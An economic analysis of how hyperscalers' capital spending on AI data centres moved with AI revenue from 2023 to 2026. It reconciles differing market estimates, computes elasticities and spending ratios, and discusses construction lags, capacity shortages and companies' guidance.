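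SiliconANGLE points out that Azure's revenue includes the computing that runs ChatGPT. If Microsoft counted OpenAI's whole $17 billion bill in its AI business, OpenAI provided about three quarters of that business's revenue in 2025. Microsoft probably counts some of the bill elsewhere. For example, Efrati mentions in *‘AI Native’ Startups Pass $15 Billion in Annualized Revenue* that OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue under their partnership, and Microsoft may not treat that as AI sales. Microsoft had also invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. IDC (2026), a market research firm, thinks outsiders would find it nearly impossible to separate such circular flows from ordinary demand, since none of the companies has a reason to publish the split.

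### Why published totals differ by a factor of forty

Five estimates of the AI market in 2025 measure very different things. Dubach compares four of them, which range from $37 billion to nearly $1.5 trillion. The fifth, around $60 billion, comes from *Ten things I'm thinking about AI* (2025), an essay that appears to be by Exponential View.

| Estimate for 2025 | $ billions | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
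| Menlo Ventures | 37 | Generative AI bought by US businesses |
| Exponential View | 60 | Generative AI revenue worldwide |
| Dubach's sum of company figures | 100–135 | Run rates of labs, cloud companies and software firms, many from early 2026 |
| IDC | 307 | Business spending on all kinds of AI: software, services and some hardware |
| Gartner | 1,478 | Nearly everything with AI in it, including phones, PCs, servers and chips |

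Menlo, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 495 American executives and managers who buy AI for their companies. Its total excludes consumers, other countries, models that businesses run through cloud services, and AI features in existing software. In *What AI is actually worth*, stevenc81 adds about $12 billion for consumer subscriptions to get $49 billion for the United States. That would leave only $11 billion of the $60 billion for the rest of the world, which looks low because the industry's main product has users almost everywhere. Either Menlo's total is too high, some of the consumer spending is foreign, or the $60 billion is too low.

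Later figures from Exponential View make $60 billion look reasonable for 2025. According to The AI Daily Brief, the firm counted $110 billion of revenue over the 12 months to mid-2026, after removing double counting. DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, quotes $30 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The annual rate was $175 billion by June, so the second quarter probably brought in about $40 billion. That leaves $40 billion for the second half of 2025. For the year to total $60 billion, the first half would need to have brought in about $20 billion. Revenue would then have doubled between the two halves, which is well within the growth rates the labs were achieving.

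Dubach's total is higher than the $60 billion figure largely because it uses later data. He counts OpenAI at $25 billion and Anthropic at $19 billion, their run rates in early 2026, but the two companies together booked $17.7 billion in 2025. Using the run rates instead of booked revenue adds $26 billion to his total. Dubach acknowledges that booked revenue for 2025 was much lower than his total.

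IDC's figure is bigger mainly because it also covers older kinds of AI, such as software that banks use to detect fraud. Generative AI made up about 17% of the AI spending that IDC measured in 2024. That share of the $307 billion would be $52 billion, not far from Exponential View's estimate.

Gartner's total includes the full price of phones and PCs that have AI features, which adds $389 billion. It also includes $477 billion of servers and chips, which is a worse problem here because much of it is the hyperscalers' own capex. Using Gartner's total as AI revenue would mean comparing capex partly with itself, and the two would almost certainly rise together. Gartner forecast only $14.2 billion for generative models, the product that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, which is less than those two companies booked.

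### Gains without a price

Companies don't report all the revenue they earn from AI as AI revenue. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to a $30 subscription and raises the price to $33. The AI revenue could be $3 if customers would otherwise have kept paying $30, nothing if the company would have raised the price anyway, or the whole $33 if customers would otherwise have left for a competitor with a better assistant. The accounts would look the same in all three cases. Dubach thinks large public companies had $15 billion to $25 billion of annualised AI revenue in early 2026 that they did not report separately.

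Advertising is potentially a much larger source of AI revenue. A company roughly the size of Meta would have had advertising sales of $135 billion in 2023 and $200 billion in 2025. If AI was responsible for 5% of those sales in both years, it brought in $6.8 billion in 2023 and $10 billion in 2025. Adding these amounts to what end customers paid directly would raise the 2025 total by only a sixth but more than triple the 2023 total. AI revenue would then have grown about sevenfold over the two years instead of 22-fold. With the same growth in capex, the elasticity of spending with respect to revenue would be about one and a half times as high.

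If AI's contribution instead rose from 1% of sales to 10%, the total would still have grown about 20-fold. The effect on growth therefore depends more on how much AI was already contributing in 2023 than on how much it contributes now. Meta was using machine learning to choose posts and advertisements long before ChatGPT, which favours a higher figure for 2023. But an estimate that removes pre-boom spending from capex should also remove pre-boom AI gains from revenue, which would lower the 2023 figure again. Even a correct figure for Meta would overstate the industry's gain if some of the advertising came at the expense of other sites.

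The series below leave out advertising gains from AI. This omission matters more for Meta than for the total, because Meta had hardly any sales that were billed to customers as AI.

ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Epoch AI (2025), when OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $13 billion. That is less than $19 a year for each user, including everything that businesses paid. People who use ChatGPT for free may benefit a great deal, but their use doesn't help pay for data centres unless OpenAI finds a way to earn money from it, for example by showing them advertisements.

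### Two series for AI revenue

The narrow series measures what end customers paid. Its 2025 figure is $60 billion, from an Exponential View essay, and the 230% growth given there implies $18 billion for 2024. The essay has no figure for 2023, but Menlo's survey series runs from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $11.5 billion in 2024 and $37 billion in 2025. Exponential View's totals are about 1.6 times Menlo's in both 2024 and 2025, and applying that ratio to Menlo's 2023 figure gives $2.7 billion.

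The level of this series is uncertain. OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller AI start-ups booked about $20 billion in 2025, assuming the two labs' share of start-up revenue was the same all year as Efrati reports for May. Adding the three cloud companies' $34 billion gives $54 billion. But if the cloud companies counted everything the labs paid them as AI revenue, $24 billion is counted twice and the total falls to $30 billion. Including firms that disclose nothing would raise either figure. China's AI companies would add little, since the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

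The estimates of revenue growth are more reliable than the estimates of its level. The two labs' booked revenue rose about 24-fold from 2023 to 2025, and the narrow series rose 22-fold. An error of the same percentage in every year's revenue would change the marginal spending ratio but not the elasticity.

The broad series is closer to what technology companies see in their own sales. It adds the labs' payments for computing, which the narrow series excludes as double counting, and an allowance for AI bundled into other products. The estimates of OpenAI's payments in 2023 and 2024 work back from the $17 billion bill, using Epoch AI's estimate of threefold annual growth. The bundled amount is the least reliable number in the table. The 2025 figure is half of $20 billion, the middle of Dubach's range, because end customers' payments in 2025 were half their annual rate in early 2026. The figures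 for earlier years assume that bundled sales grew as fast as the narrow series. Some bundled sales may already be in the narrow series. Neither series includes chips or servers.

| AI revenue, $ billions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow: end customers' payments** | **2.7** | **18** | **60** | **6.7×** | **3.3×** |
| Labs' payments for computing | 2.3 | 8 | 24 | 3.5× | 3.0× |
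| AI bundled into other products | 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 6.7× (assumed) | 3.3× (assumed) |
| **Broad: all three** | **5.5** | **29** | **94** | **5.3×** | **3.2×** |

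## How strongly spending moved with revenue

From 2024 to 2025, total capex at the five hyperscalers rose about 0.45% for each 1% rise in AI revenue. In dollars, it rose about $4.40 for each extra dollar that end customers paid for AI. Estimates for AI capex alone vary more because they depend on how much ordinary spending one subtracts. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this elasticity, so the ratios and elasticities below are original calculations from the spending and revenue tables above, except where another source is cited.

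### One set of figures, two impressions

Wachter and Wachter put total capex at $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. If AI revenue tripled over the same period, from $20 billion to $60 billion (close to what end customers paid), the elasticity is ln(381/226) / ln(60/20) = 0.522 / 1.099 = 0.48. At that elasticity, 10% more AI revenue goes with 4.6% more capex.

But much of the $226 billion had nothing to do with AI. If the companies would have spent $150 billion a year anyway, roughly what they spent in 2022 and 2023, then AI capex also tripled, from $76 billion to $231 billion, and the elasticity is 1.01. The elasticity is this close to 1 because the assumed baseline happens to be near $148.5 billion, the level at which AI capex exactly triples.

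With or without the baseline, capex rose by $155 billion while AI revenue rose by $40 billion, so the marginal spending ratio is 3.9, or $3.90 of additional capex for each additional dollar of revenue. The response can look weak if measured by the elasticity of 0.48 or strong if measured by the marginal ratio. The elasticity equals the marginal ratio divided by the average ratio of capex to revenue. Total capex averaged about 8.2 times AI revenue over the period, and 3.9 / 8.2 is 0.48. With the baseline removed, AI capex averaged 3.8 times revenue, which gives an elasticity of 1.01.

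| Baseline in both years, $ billions | AI capex, 2024 | AI capex, 2025 | Elasticity | Marginal spending ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226 | 381 | 0.48 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 176 | 331 | 0.57 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 126 | 281 | 0.73 | 3.9 |
| 150 | 76 | 231 | 1.01 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 26 | 181 | 1.77 | 3.9 |

Company statements do little to narrow down the baseline, meaning what the companies would have spent without AI. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Microsoft tied nearly all of its planned $80 billion of capex for 2025 to AI and data centres, and that Amazon did the same for "the vast majority" of its $100 billion or more. Taken literally, these statements would mean a very small baseline. But data centres also run ordinary cloud services, and a statement about 2025 plans is weak evidence of what a company would have spent otherwise.

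The marginal ratio is 3.9 only if the baseline was the same in both years. If the baseline fell from $150 billion to $100 billion because companies diverted money from ordinary servers to AI servers, then AI capex rose from $76 billion to $281 billion, the marginal ratio is 5.1, and the elasticity is 1.2.

It is also possible that ordinary spending would have kept growing. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the five companies' capex at about $97 billion in 2020, and Vanguard puts it at $159 billion in 2022. Capex was therefore growing 28% a year before ChatGPT. Two more years at that pace would have taken it to $260 billion in 2024, almost exactly what the companies spent in that calendar year. On that baseline, AI added almost nothing to capex in 2024, so the elasticity for 2025 is meaningless.

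Exponential View draws a gentler trend. The Business Engineer reports its estimate that $535 billion of a projected $848 billion in 2026 capex, including specialist cloud companies, is above the pre-AI trend, which leaves $313 billion for the trend itself. If the trend rose by a steady percentage from $160 billion in 2022, it was about $224 billion in 2024 and $265 billion in 2025. Exponential View's totals for those years are $268 billion and $459 billion, so AI capex rose from $44 billion to $194 billion, and the elasticity is above 1.3 if revenue tripled. But capex in 2023 was well below this trend, which would make AI spending negative in a year when Microsoft was already building for OpenAI. A flat or slowly rising baseline seems more believable, at least for the first two years of the boom.

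### The range across spending and revenue series

The worked example used round revenue figures and mixed accounting years. The next table instead compares the calendar-year total and the three AI capex series with the narrow and broad revenue series.

| Dollars of capex per dollar of AI revenue | Total capex | AI capex, low | AI capex, central | AI capex, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, narrow revenue, 2023 | 60 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 17 |
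| Ratio, narrow revenue, 2024 | 15 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Ratio, narrow revenue, 2025 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Ratio, broad revenue, 2025 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Marginal ratio, narrow, 2023–24 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Marginal ratio, narrow, 2024–25 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Marginal ratio, broad, 2024–25 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Other estimates of the ratio are similar. In August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) expected AI revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google to equal about 10% of their capex for the year, which was then expected to reach $240 billion. The three companies actually spent about $341 billion and had estimated AI sales of $34 billion, so both figures were higher than expected but the ratio was still about 10%. Dubach compares $63.2 billion of revenue, counting only amounts supported by filings or by dollar figures from executives, with about $690 billion of capex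 planned for 2026. That is nearly $11 of capex per dollar of revenue, a ratio that is high partly because it compares revenue already disclosed by May with spending for the whole year.

Servers bought in 2025 will earn revenue for several years, so a ratio of 4.3 doesn't mean that companies lost $3.30 on every dollar of sales. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simplified condition for the spending to pay off. A year's AI revenue has to cover that year's capex divided by the equipment's useful life, plus running costs and a return on all the capital invested. With $260 billion of capex and a five-year life, the first item is $52 billion. End customers paid about $60 billion, which leaves only about $8 billion for electricity, staff and investors.

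The elasticities from the same series are as follows.

| Elasticity of capex with respect to AI revenue | Total capex | AI capex, low | AI capex, central | AI capex, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow revenue, 2023–24 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Broad revenue, 2023–24 | 0.29 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Narrow revenue, 2024–25 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Broad revenue, 2024–25 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
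| Narrow revenue, 2023–25 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Broad revenue, 2023–25 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Over the two years combined, the elasticity of AI capex with respect to AI revenue is between 0.67 and 0.90 for every pair of series. AI revenue therefore grew faster than AI capex, which is why the ratios in the previous table fell. Using broad instead of narrow revenue hardly changes the elasticity, because the two revenue series grew at similar rates, but it lowers the marginal ratio by about a third.

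The central estimate of the elasticity for 2024–25 is 0.68, compared with 1.01 in the worked example. Using the narrow revenue series, which grew 3.3-fold, lowers the elasticity from 1.01 to 0.92. Moving Microsoft and Oracle to calendar years and adding Microsoft's leases, with a baseline of $148 billion, lowers it further to 0.80. The rest of the fall comes from averaging in the estimate based on chip purchases, which grew more slowly in 2025. These choices are all defensible, and together they lower the estimate by a third.

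It is unclear whether the response grew stronger or weaker. The elasticity with respect to narrow revenue rose from 0.26 in the first year to 0.45 in the second for total capex, but fell from 0.87 to 0.68 for central AI capex. Total capex in 2023 was mostly ordinary spending, which diluted the early growth in AI capex, and this effect faded as AI's share grew. The elasticity fell most steeply for the low AI capex series, but that series is also the least consistent over time, because its 2023 value comes from subtracting a baseline and its later values come from chip purchases.

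The definition of revenue can matter as much as the baseline if it changes the starting point. *Investing Big in GenAI Today*, by the market research firm TBR, estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle earned more than $12 billion from AI services in 2023 and forecasts 71% growth for 2024. That estimate includes older kinds of AI, so it is far above the $2.7 billion of narrow revenue. The four companies' total capex rose from $133 billion in 2023 to $223 billion in 2024, which gives an elasticity of 0.96 if the forecast was right. The narrow series gives 0.26 for the same year. Neither figure is wrong, but the one based on TBR's data matches spending and revenue more closely because both measures are broad, covering spending on all computing and revenue from all AI.

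The other extreme is to count only the labs' revenue. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later, according to You and Bye. On this measure, the elasticity of total capex falls to 0.35.

Figures for 2026 give a partial check on whether the elasticity of about 0.45 was a fluke. *Madness and mayhem* (Azhar, 2026) puts annualized AI revenue in October 2026 at 4.2 times its level a year earlier. Wachter and Wachter forecast capital spending of $755 billion for 2026, about twice the 2025 total. The elasticity is again 0.48, or 0.67 with a $150 billion baseline removed, down from about 1.0 in the worked example. The two measures are converging because the baseline is becoming a small part of total spending, so how it is treated will matter less for future years than for 2023 to 2025. The comparison is loose because it sets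 an October run rate against a calendar-year forecast.

### Cloud revenue as a yardstick

Cloud revenue requires less guesswork because Microsoft, Google and Amazon publish it every quarter. The Information found that capex at the three companies grew much faster than their cloud revenue between 2023 and 2024. The gap narrowed over the following twelve months it examined, when Microsoft's capex rose 38% and Azure's revenue 34%, while Google's capex rose 35% and its cloud revenue 31%.

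These figures imply an elasticity of about 1.1 at both companies, more than twice the figure for AI revenue. The spending is largely the same in both cases, but cloud revenue started from a large base and grew far more slowly than AI revenue. The elasticity is higher still when measured against total revenue. According to Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue*, the five hyperscalers' capex has grown more than twice as fast as their total revenue since early 2021. The same spending can therefore look very responsive or rather unresponsive to revenue, depending on which revenue is counted.

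The Information writes that the companies "are beginning to see revenues catch up", but this is true only of growth rates. If capex grows 38% and revenue 34%, capex still rises relative to revenue. The gap between the growth rates also seems to have narrowed only briefly. Platformonomics finds that Microsoft's capex grew 56% in 2025 and Google's grew 74%, while Google's cloud revenue was growing at around 32% in the middle of the year.

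Amazon allows the clearest comparison because it reports both capex and revenue for AWS. AWS capex fell gradually as a share of AWS revenue from 2015 to 2023. According to Platformonomics, capex then doubled in 2024 and rose another 81% in 2025, reaching more than 75% of revenue. Google's total capex corresponds much less closely to its cloud sales, as expected given that its data centres also serve Search and YouTube.

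### Differences between companies

The companies with the most AI sales did not raise capex the most, at least after 2023, which suggests that AI sales were not the main reason for the spending. The table leaves out Oracle, which has no comparable AI revenue figure. Alphabet's revenue figure is an analysts' estimate for its cloud business alone.

| Company | Capex 2023, $ billions | Capex 2025, $ billions | Growth, 2023–25 | Growth in 2025 alone | AI revenue 2025, $ billions |
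|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 41 | 118 | 2.9× | 56% | 22 |
| Amazon | 53 | 132 | 2.5× | 59% | 9 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 91 | 2.8× | 74% | 2.4 |
| Meta | 28 | 72 | 2.6× | 84% | almost none |

All four companies raised their capex between 2.5 and 2.9 times in two years, although Microsoft had about nine times as much AI revenue as Google's cloud business, and Meta had hardly any. In 2025 alone, the less AI a company sold, the faster its capex grew. That is the opposite of what one would expect, but I wouldn't put much weight on the 2025 pattern.

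Four companies would fall into this exact order by chance one time in 24, and the result depends on the starting year. Measured from 2022, Microsoft's capex grew fourfold and the other three companies' grew less than threefold, because Microsoft was already building in 2023 while Amazon and Meta were cutting back.

Meta's capital spending is the hardest to explain by AI sales, because the company had no cloud business through which to rent out its machines. Platformonomics questions whether better advertising is enough to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of capex. AI revenue figures such as Epoch AI's exclude any gains from better advertising, so Meta's spending is good evidence that capex can rise steeply without AI sales, but weaker evidence that it can rise without any financial gain from AI.

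Like Meta, Apple sells little AI computing and could easily have afforded to build. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes Apple's AI investment as relatively cautious, with no increase in capital spending like those at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The paper used a language model to score how deeply each company used AI, from 1 to 5, based on its annual reports. Since 2023, Apple has been the only one of the seven largest technology companies to score below 5. Apple and Meta are both rich and have almost no AI sales, yet they made opposite decisions, so something other than AI revenue must explain the difference, perhaps Meta's existing use of AI in advertising or a different view of what AI will become.

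### Why a regression cannot settle the matter

The slope from a regression of log capex on log AI revenue, using quarterly data, would mean very little, even though it would look convincing.

If capex (C) grows at a constant rate g and revenue (R) at a constant rate h, then ln C = a + gt and ln R = b + ht. Solving the second equation for t and substituting into the first gives ln C = constant + (g/h) ln R. A regression of ln C on ln R would therefore fit perfectly, with a slope of g/h, the ratio of the two growth rates, whether or not either series influenced the other.

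Epoch AI estimates that capex grew 72% a year over eleven quarters, and separately estimates that OpenAI's revenue grew 3.2-fold a year. Dividing the logs of these growth factors gives a slope of ln 1.72 / ln 3.2, or 0.47. The 66% to 78% interval for capex growth gives a range of 0.44 to 0.50 for the slope. That range would be just as narrow if hyperscaler executives had ignored OpenAI's sales, so it doesn't show that spending responded to revenue.

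The usual regression statistics can suggest that one series has a strong, precisely measured effect on another when the two are unrelated but both grow steadily. In an invented example, a bakery chain's sales grow 10% a quarter while capex grows 14.5% a quarter, as it did on Epoch AI's trend. Each series also has random ups and downs of about 5% that are unrelated to the other. Over eleven quarters, a regression of log capex on log bakery sales would typically explain about 96% of the variation in capex, with a slope of around 1.4 and a conventional 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 1.6.

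The standard remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, which tests whether capex grew unusually fast in the quarters when revenue did. In the bakery example, the relationship would disappear. For AI, eleven quarters give only ten changes, and with ten observations a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to pass the usual significance test. The quarterly data are also poor. A single large lease can push up one quarter's capex, and most quarterly AI revenue figures come from fitting a smooth curve through a few scattered disclosures, which removes the variation the test needs. Even a clear correlation would not show which series was responding to the other, or after what delay.

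Treating the companies separately would give 55 observations instead of 11, but they wouldn't be independent. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* describes the cloud companies as a "ruthless oligopoly" and argues that optimism about AI is only one reason for their spending. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* calls their capex partly defensive, since a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with labs. If the unexpected part of each company's spending has a correlation of 0.8 with that of every other, the five provide about as much information about a shared cause as 1.2 independent companies (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8)). The 55 observations would then be equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

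Rivalry also changes what the slope means. Suppose strong AI sales lead Microsoft to add $10 billion of capex, and three rivals each add $5 billion to keep up. Total capex rises by $25 billion, and a regression on industry totals would attribute all of it to AI revenue, although only $10 billion was a response to sales. The $25 billion figure may be right for forecasting the whole industry's spending. It would be wrong for predicting how one company responds to extra revenue, and it would no longer hold for the industry if the rivals stopped trying to keep up.

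The closest published estimates don't measure how AI capital spending responded to AI revenue. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, estimates a relationship between AI investment and model capability, without using AI revenue. Its model behaves differently depending on whether an elasticity is above or below about 2.47. All of its regional estimates lie less than 0.7 standard errors from that threshold, and about two would be needed to rule out either case. Exponential View's elasticity of 1.2 to 1.8, which The Business Engineer calls the most important economic variable in the whole cycle, measures how much more AI output customers buy when its price falls.

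Yu and colleagues find no significant correlation between AI adoption and capital spending in ten years of data on 510 large American companies. Most companies that adopt AI rent it through a cloud service, so adopting it doesn't require them to change their own capital spending. The surge took place at fewer than six companies over two years, so adding 500 other companies to the sample provides almost no information about why it happened.

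## Which came first: timing, construction delays and shortages

Microsoft began raising its capital spending in the spring of 2023, when AI added almost nothing to its sales. Amazon and Google followed in 2024, when AI revenue was already growing fast. By then computing capacity was scarce, so each new data centre also let its owner sell more AI. The timing is therefore better evidence of whether revenue drove spending at the start of the boom than in its later years.

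### The quarterly sequence

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In July 2023 Microsoft reported capex of $10.7 billion for April to June. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that capex would rise every quarter until June 2024, but that growth from AI services would be "gradual". She expected Azure to grow 25% or 26% in the next quarter, with AI contributing about 2 percentage points of that growth.

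Microsoft's capex that quarter was $11.2 billion, up 70% on a year earlier, according to Platformonomics (2023). That was an increase of about $4.6 billion. SiliconANGLE's later estimate of Azure's size implies that 2 points of Azure growth were worth roughly $0.2 billion a quarter. Hood said that some of the new spending was for ordinary cloud computing, but even a small part of the $4.6 billion would far exceed the AI sales.

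| Quarter | Amazon capex, $ billions | Alphabet capex, $ billions | Microsoft capex, $ billions | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2023 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 11.2 | Microsoft expects AI to add 2 points to Azure's growth |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 14.6 | 11.0 | – | OpenAI's run rate reaches $2 billion |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | 14 | 12 | 14 | – |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | – | – | 19.0 | AI adds 8 points to Azure's growth |
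| Oct–Dec 2024 | 27.8 | 14.3 | 22.6 | AI adds 13 points; Microsoft's AI run rate passes $13 billion |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 31.4 | 22.4 | – | Analysts put AI sales at $3 billion for Azure and $2 billion for AWS |

The late 2023 figures for Amazon and Alphabet come from growth rates in Platformonomics (2025). The early 2024 figures come from Tunguz, who labels Amazon's $14 billion as AWS spending, although it is probably the whole company's.

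AI was a noticeable part of Azure's revenue by around the end of 2023, two or three quarters after Microsoft had started to spend more. Microsoft reported that in the last quarter of 2024 AI services grew 157% from a year earlier and contributed 13 points of Azure's 31% growth, so they must have made up about 8% of Azure's revenue in the last quarter of 2023 (13 / 1.57). By the end of 2024 they made up about 16%.

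### What the flat total for 2023 hides

Amazon cut its capex by about $13 billion, or 20%, in 2023, while Microsoft raised its own by $12.8 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024). Roughly $10 billion of Amazon's cut fell outside AWS. The company had doubled its warehouse network during the pandemic and was still dealing with the excess.

Spending within data centres was also shifting from ordinary servers to AI chips. Worldwide data-centre investment grew only 4% in 2023, while revenue from AI chips grew 224%, according to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro reported by CIO Dive. Server shipments fell 8%, according to Telecompetitor, which also used Dell'Oro's data.

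Dell'Oro traces much of the fall in ordinary server purchases to 2022, when supply problems led buyers to order too many servers, which they then had to use up. They would probably have bought fewer in 2023 even without ChatGPT, so not all of the fall came from companies giving up ordinary servers to pay for AI. If they would have cut back anyway, the AI spending was additional, and a 2022 baseline makes it look too small.

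Platformonomics estimates that Microsoft spent about $9 billion extra on AI in 2023, because its capex jumped by 4% of revenue after years of holding steady. That is most of the $13 billion in AI capex left after subtracting a baseline for all five hyperscalers. Someone looking only at total capex would date the boom to 2024 and might conclude that the companies had waited a year for sales to appear.

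Amazon's late start may not have been entirely its own choice. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) suggests that AWS had trouble increasing its AI spending in 2023, partly because it was not used to dealing with a supplier as powerful as Nvidia. A company's recorded spending can lag well behind its decision to spend.

### How long it takes to build

Epoch AI estimates how long an AI company has to wait for more computing, depending on what is holding it back.

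| What the company needs | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of its own chips | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre, using about a gigawatt | 1–3 years |
| A very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| More output from an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Construction times vary widely. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to take four to five years. Some of the waiting can overlap, since a company can order chips during construction. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in the scale of investment adds about a year.

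Chips arrive sooner than buildings, so recent sales can influence chip purchases more easily. Microsoft said in July 2024 that about half of its capex over the past year had gone on land, buildings and finance leases, which it expected to use for 15 years or more. Most of the rest went on servers, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would buy these only when it saw demand. Microsoft had to commit to the buildings much earlier. On the company's January 2025 call, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the capacity then coming into use came from investments over the past three years, so some of the work may have begun before ChatGPT's release.

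An invented example shows how these delays distort same-year comparisons of spending and revenue. A cloud company approves a large data centre in 2023, pays for it in 2024 and opens it in January 2025. Its capex rises from $5 billion in 2023 to $15 billion in 2024. Its AI revenue is $0.2 billion in 2022, $1 billion in 2023, $4 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025.

| Revenue growth compared with the rise in capex | Extra revenue, $ billions | Marginal spending ratio | Elasticity |
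|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, when the company decided | 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.68 |
| 2024, when it paid | 3 | 3.3 | 0.79 |
| 2025, when the data centre opened | 6 | 1.7 | 1.20 |

The company could not have known its 2024 revenue when it made the decision, and the data centre earned nothing until 2025. Comparing spending and revenue in the same year therefore shows neither how the company responded to sales nor what its spending earned. If it was responding to sales at all, the relevant figures are in the 2023 row.

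The elasticity in the real data also depends on the lag. Comparing central AI capex growth in 2025 with revenue growth in 2024 lowers it from 0.68 to 0.43. A one-year lag is probably too long for chips and too short for many buildings.

### When capacity limits revenue

A company's AI revenue can't exceed what its customers want to buy or what its machines can supply. Suppose customers want $10 billion of computing a year at current prices, but the company has only enough machines to sell $6 billion. A new data centre adds $2 billion of capacity, and revenue rises to $8 billion although demand hasn't changed. Spending and revenue have risen together because spending raised revenue. In a study of how revenue affects spending, economists call this reverse causation.

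Executives said in 2024 and 2025 that cloud revenue depended on how quickly they could add capacity. Microsoft predicted in July 2024 that Azure's growth would speed up in the first half of 2025 as its investments added AI capacity. The following January, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said AI revenue had beaten expectations because staff had brought some delivery dates forward: "When you're capacity constrained, weeks matter". On Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call*, the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, warned that cloud growth would vary because "revenues are correlated with the timing of deployment of new capacity". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AWS could have grown faster with more capacity, and Data Center Knowledge reports that he blamed shortages of chips and electricity.

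Shortages also hide demand. In the example, a company that built enough to serve all $10 billion of demand would seem to be overspending relative to its $6 billion of revenue, even if every customer was ready to pay.

Executives' statements about shortages warrant caution because a shortage both excuses weak sales and justifies more spending. SiliconANGLE's *Investors cool on cloud but CEOs double down* (2025) reports that all three cloud companies fell slightly short of analysts' revenue forecasts for the last quarter of 2024, and that all three mentioned a lack of capacity. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft blamed capacity for Azure's disappointing results. But on the earnings call, Hood said the problem was in sales of ordinary cloud services, where Microsoft had changed its sales methods, and that AI sales had beaten expectations.

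The companies also kept pushing back their forecasts of when the shortage would end. In January 2025 Microsoft expected AI capacity to roughly match demand by June, and in February Amazon expected its own limits to ease in the second half of the year. By August, according to SiliconANGLE, Microsoft expected the shortage to last through December and Amazon said it would need several more quarters. In October Microsoft's CFO, Amy Hood, told investors, "We know we're behind" (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). Demand may have kept growing faster than the companies expected, but they could also have kept using the shortage as an excuse because it had worked before.

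The companies' actions are more persuasive. Microsoft spent billions of dollars renting chips from CoreWeave, Oracle and others, which would make little sense if it had suitable machines idle. There is also outside evidence that chips were scarce. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

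The shortage was probably real, but its size is unknown. It depends on the price, and the companies haven't said how many customers would still be waiting if they charged more. Google can also move machines between Search, its AI researchers and its cloud customers, so when it runs short of cloud capacity, that is partly because it chose to use the machines elsewhere.

### Guidance, forecasts and outcomes

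If the companies had fixed their spending years in advance, actual spending should have been close to their plans. The plans they gave for 2024 were too vague to test this. Early that year, Amazon said only that capex would rise, Google said it would be "notably larger" and Microsoft said it would "increase materially". Their capex rose by 57%, 63% and 83%, respectively.

In October 2024 Amazon forecast $75 billion of capital spending for the year. GeekWire reports that it spent about $78 billion, on what seems to be Amazon's own net measure, so the forecast was only slightly low. Platformonomics instead compares the forecast with an outcome of $83.9 billion.

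For 2025 the companies gave numbers.

| Company | Plan in early 2025, $ billions | Outcome, $ billions | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 75 | 91 | 21% |
| Amazon, its own net measure | 105 | 128 | 22% |
| Meta | 60–65 | 72 | 11–20% |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 88 | 88 | None |

By January 2025, Microsoft had spent about $43 billion in the first half of its financial year, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected spending in each of the next two quarters to be similar to the previous quarter's $22.6 billion. That adds up to about $88 billion, which is what Microsoft spent, though news reports usually gave its plan as $80 billion. With only two quarters left, it had probably ordered most of the equipment already.

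Microsoft's spending soon exceeded its forecasts. The company expected to spend about $30 billion between July and September 2025 but spent $34.9 billion. Hood had also predicted that spending would grow more slowly in the financial year starting that July, but in the first half of that year it was about 70% higher than in the same period a year earlier.

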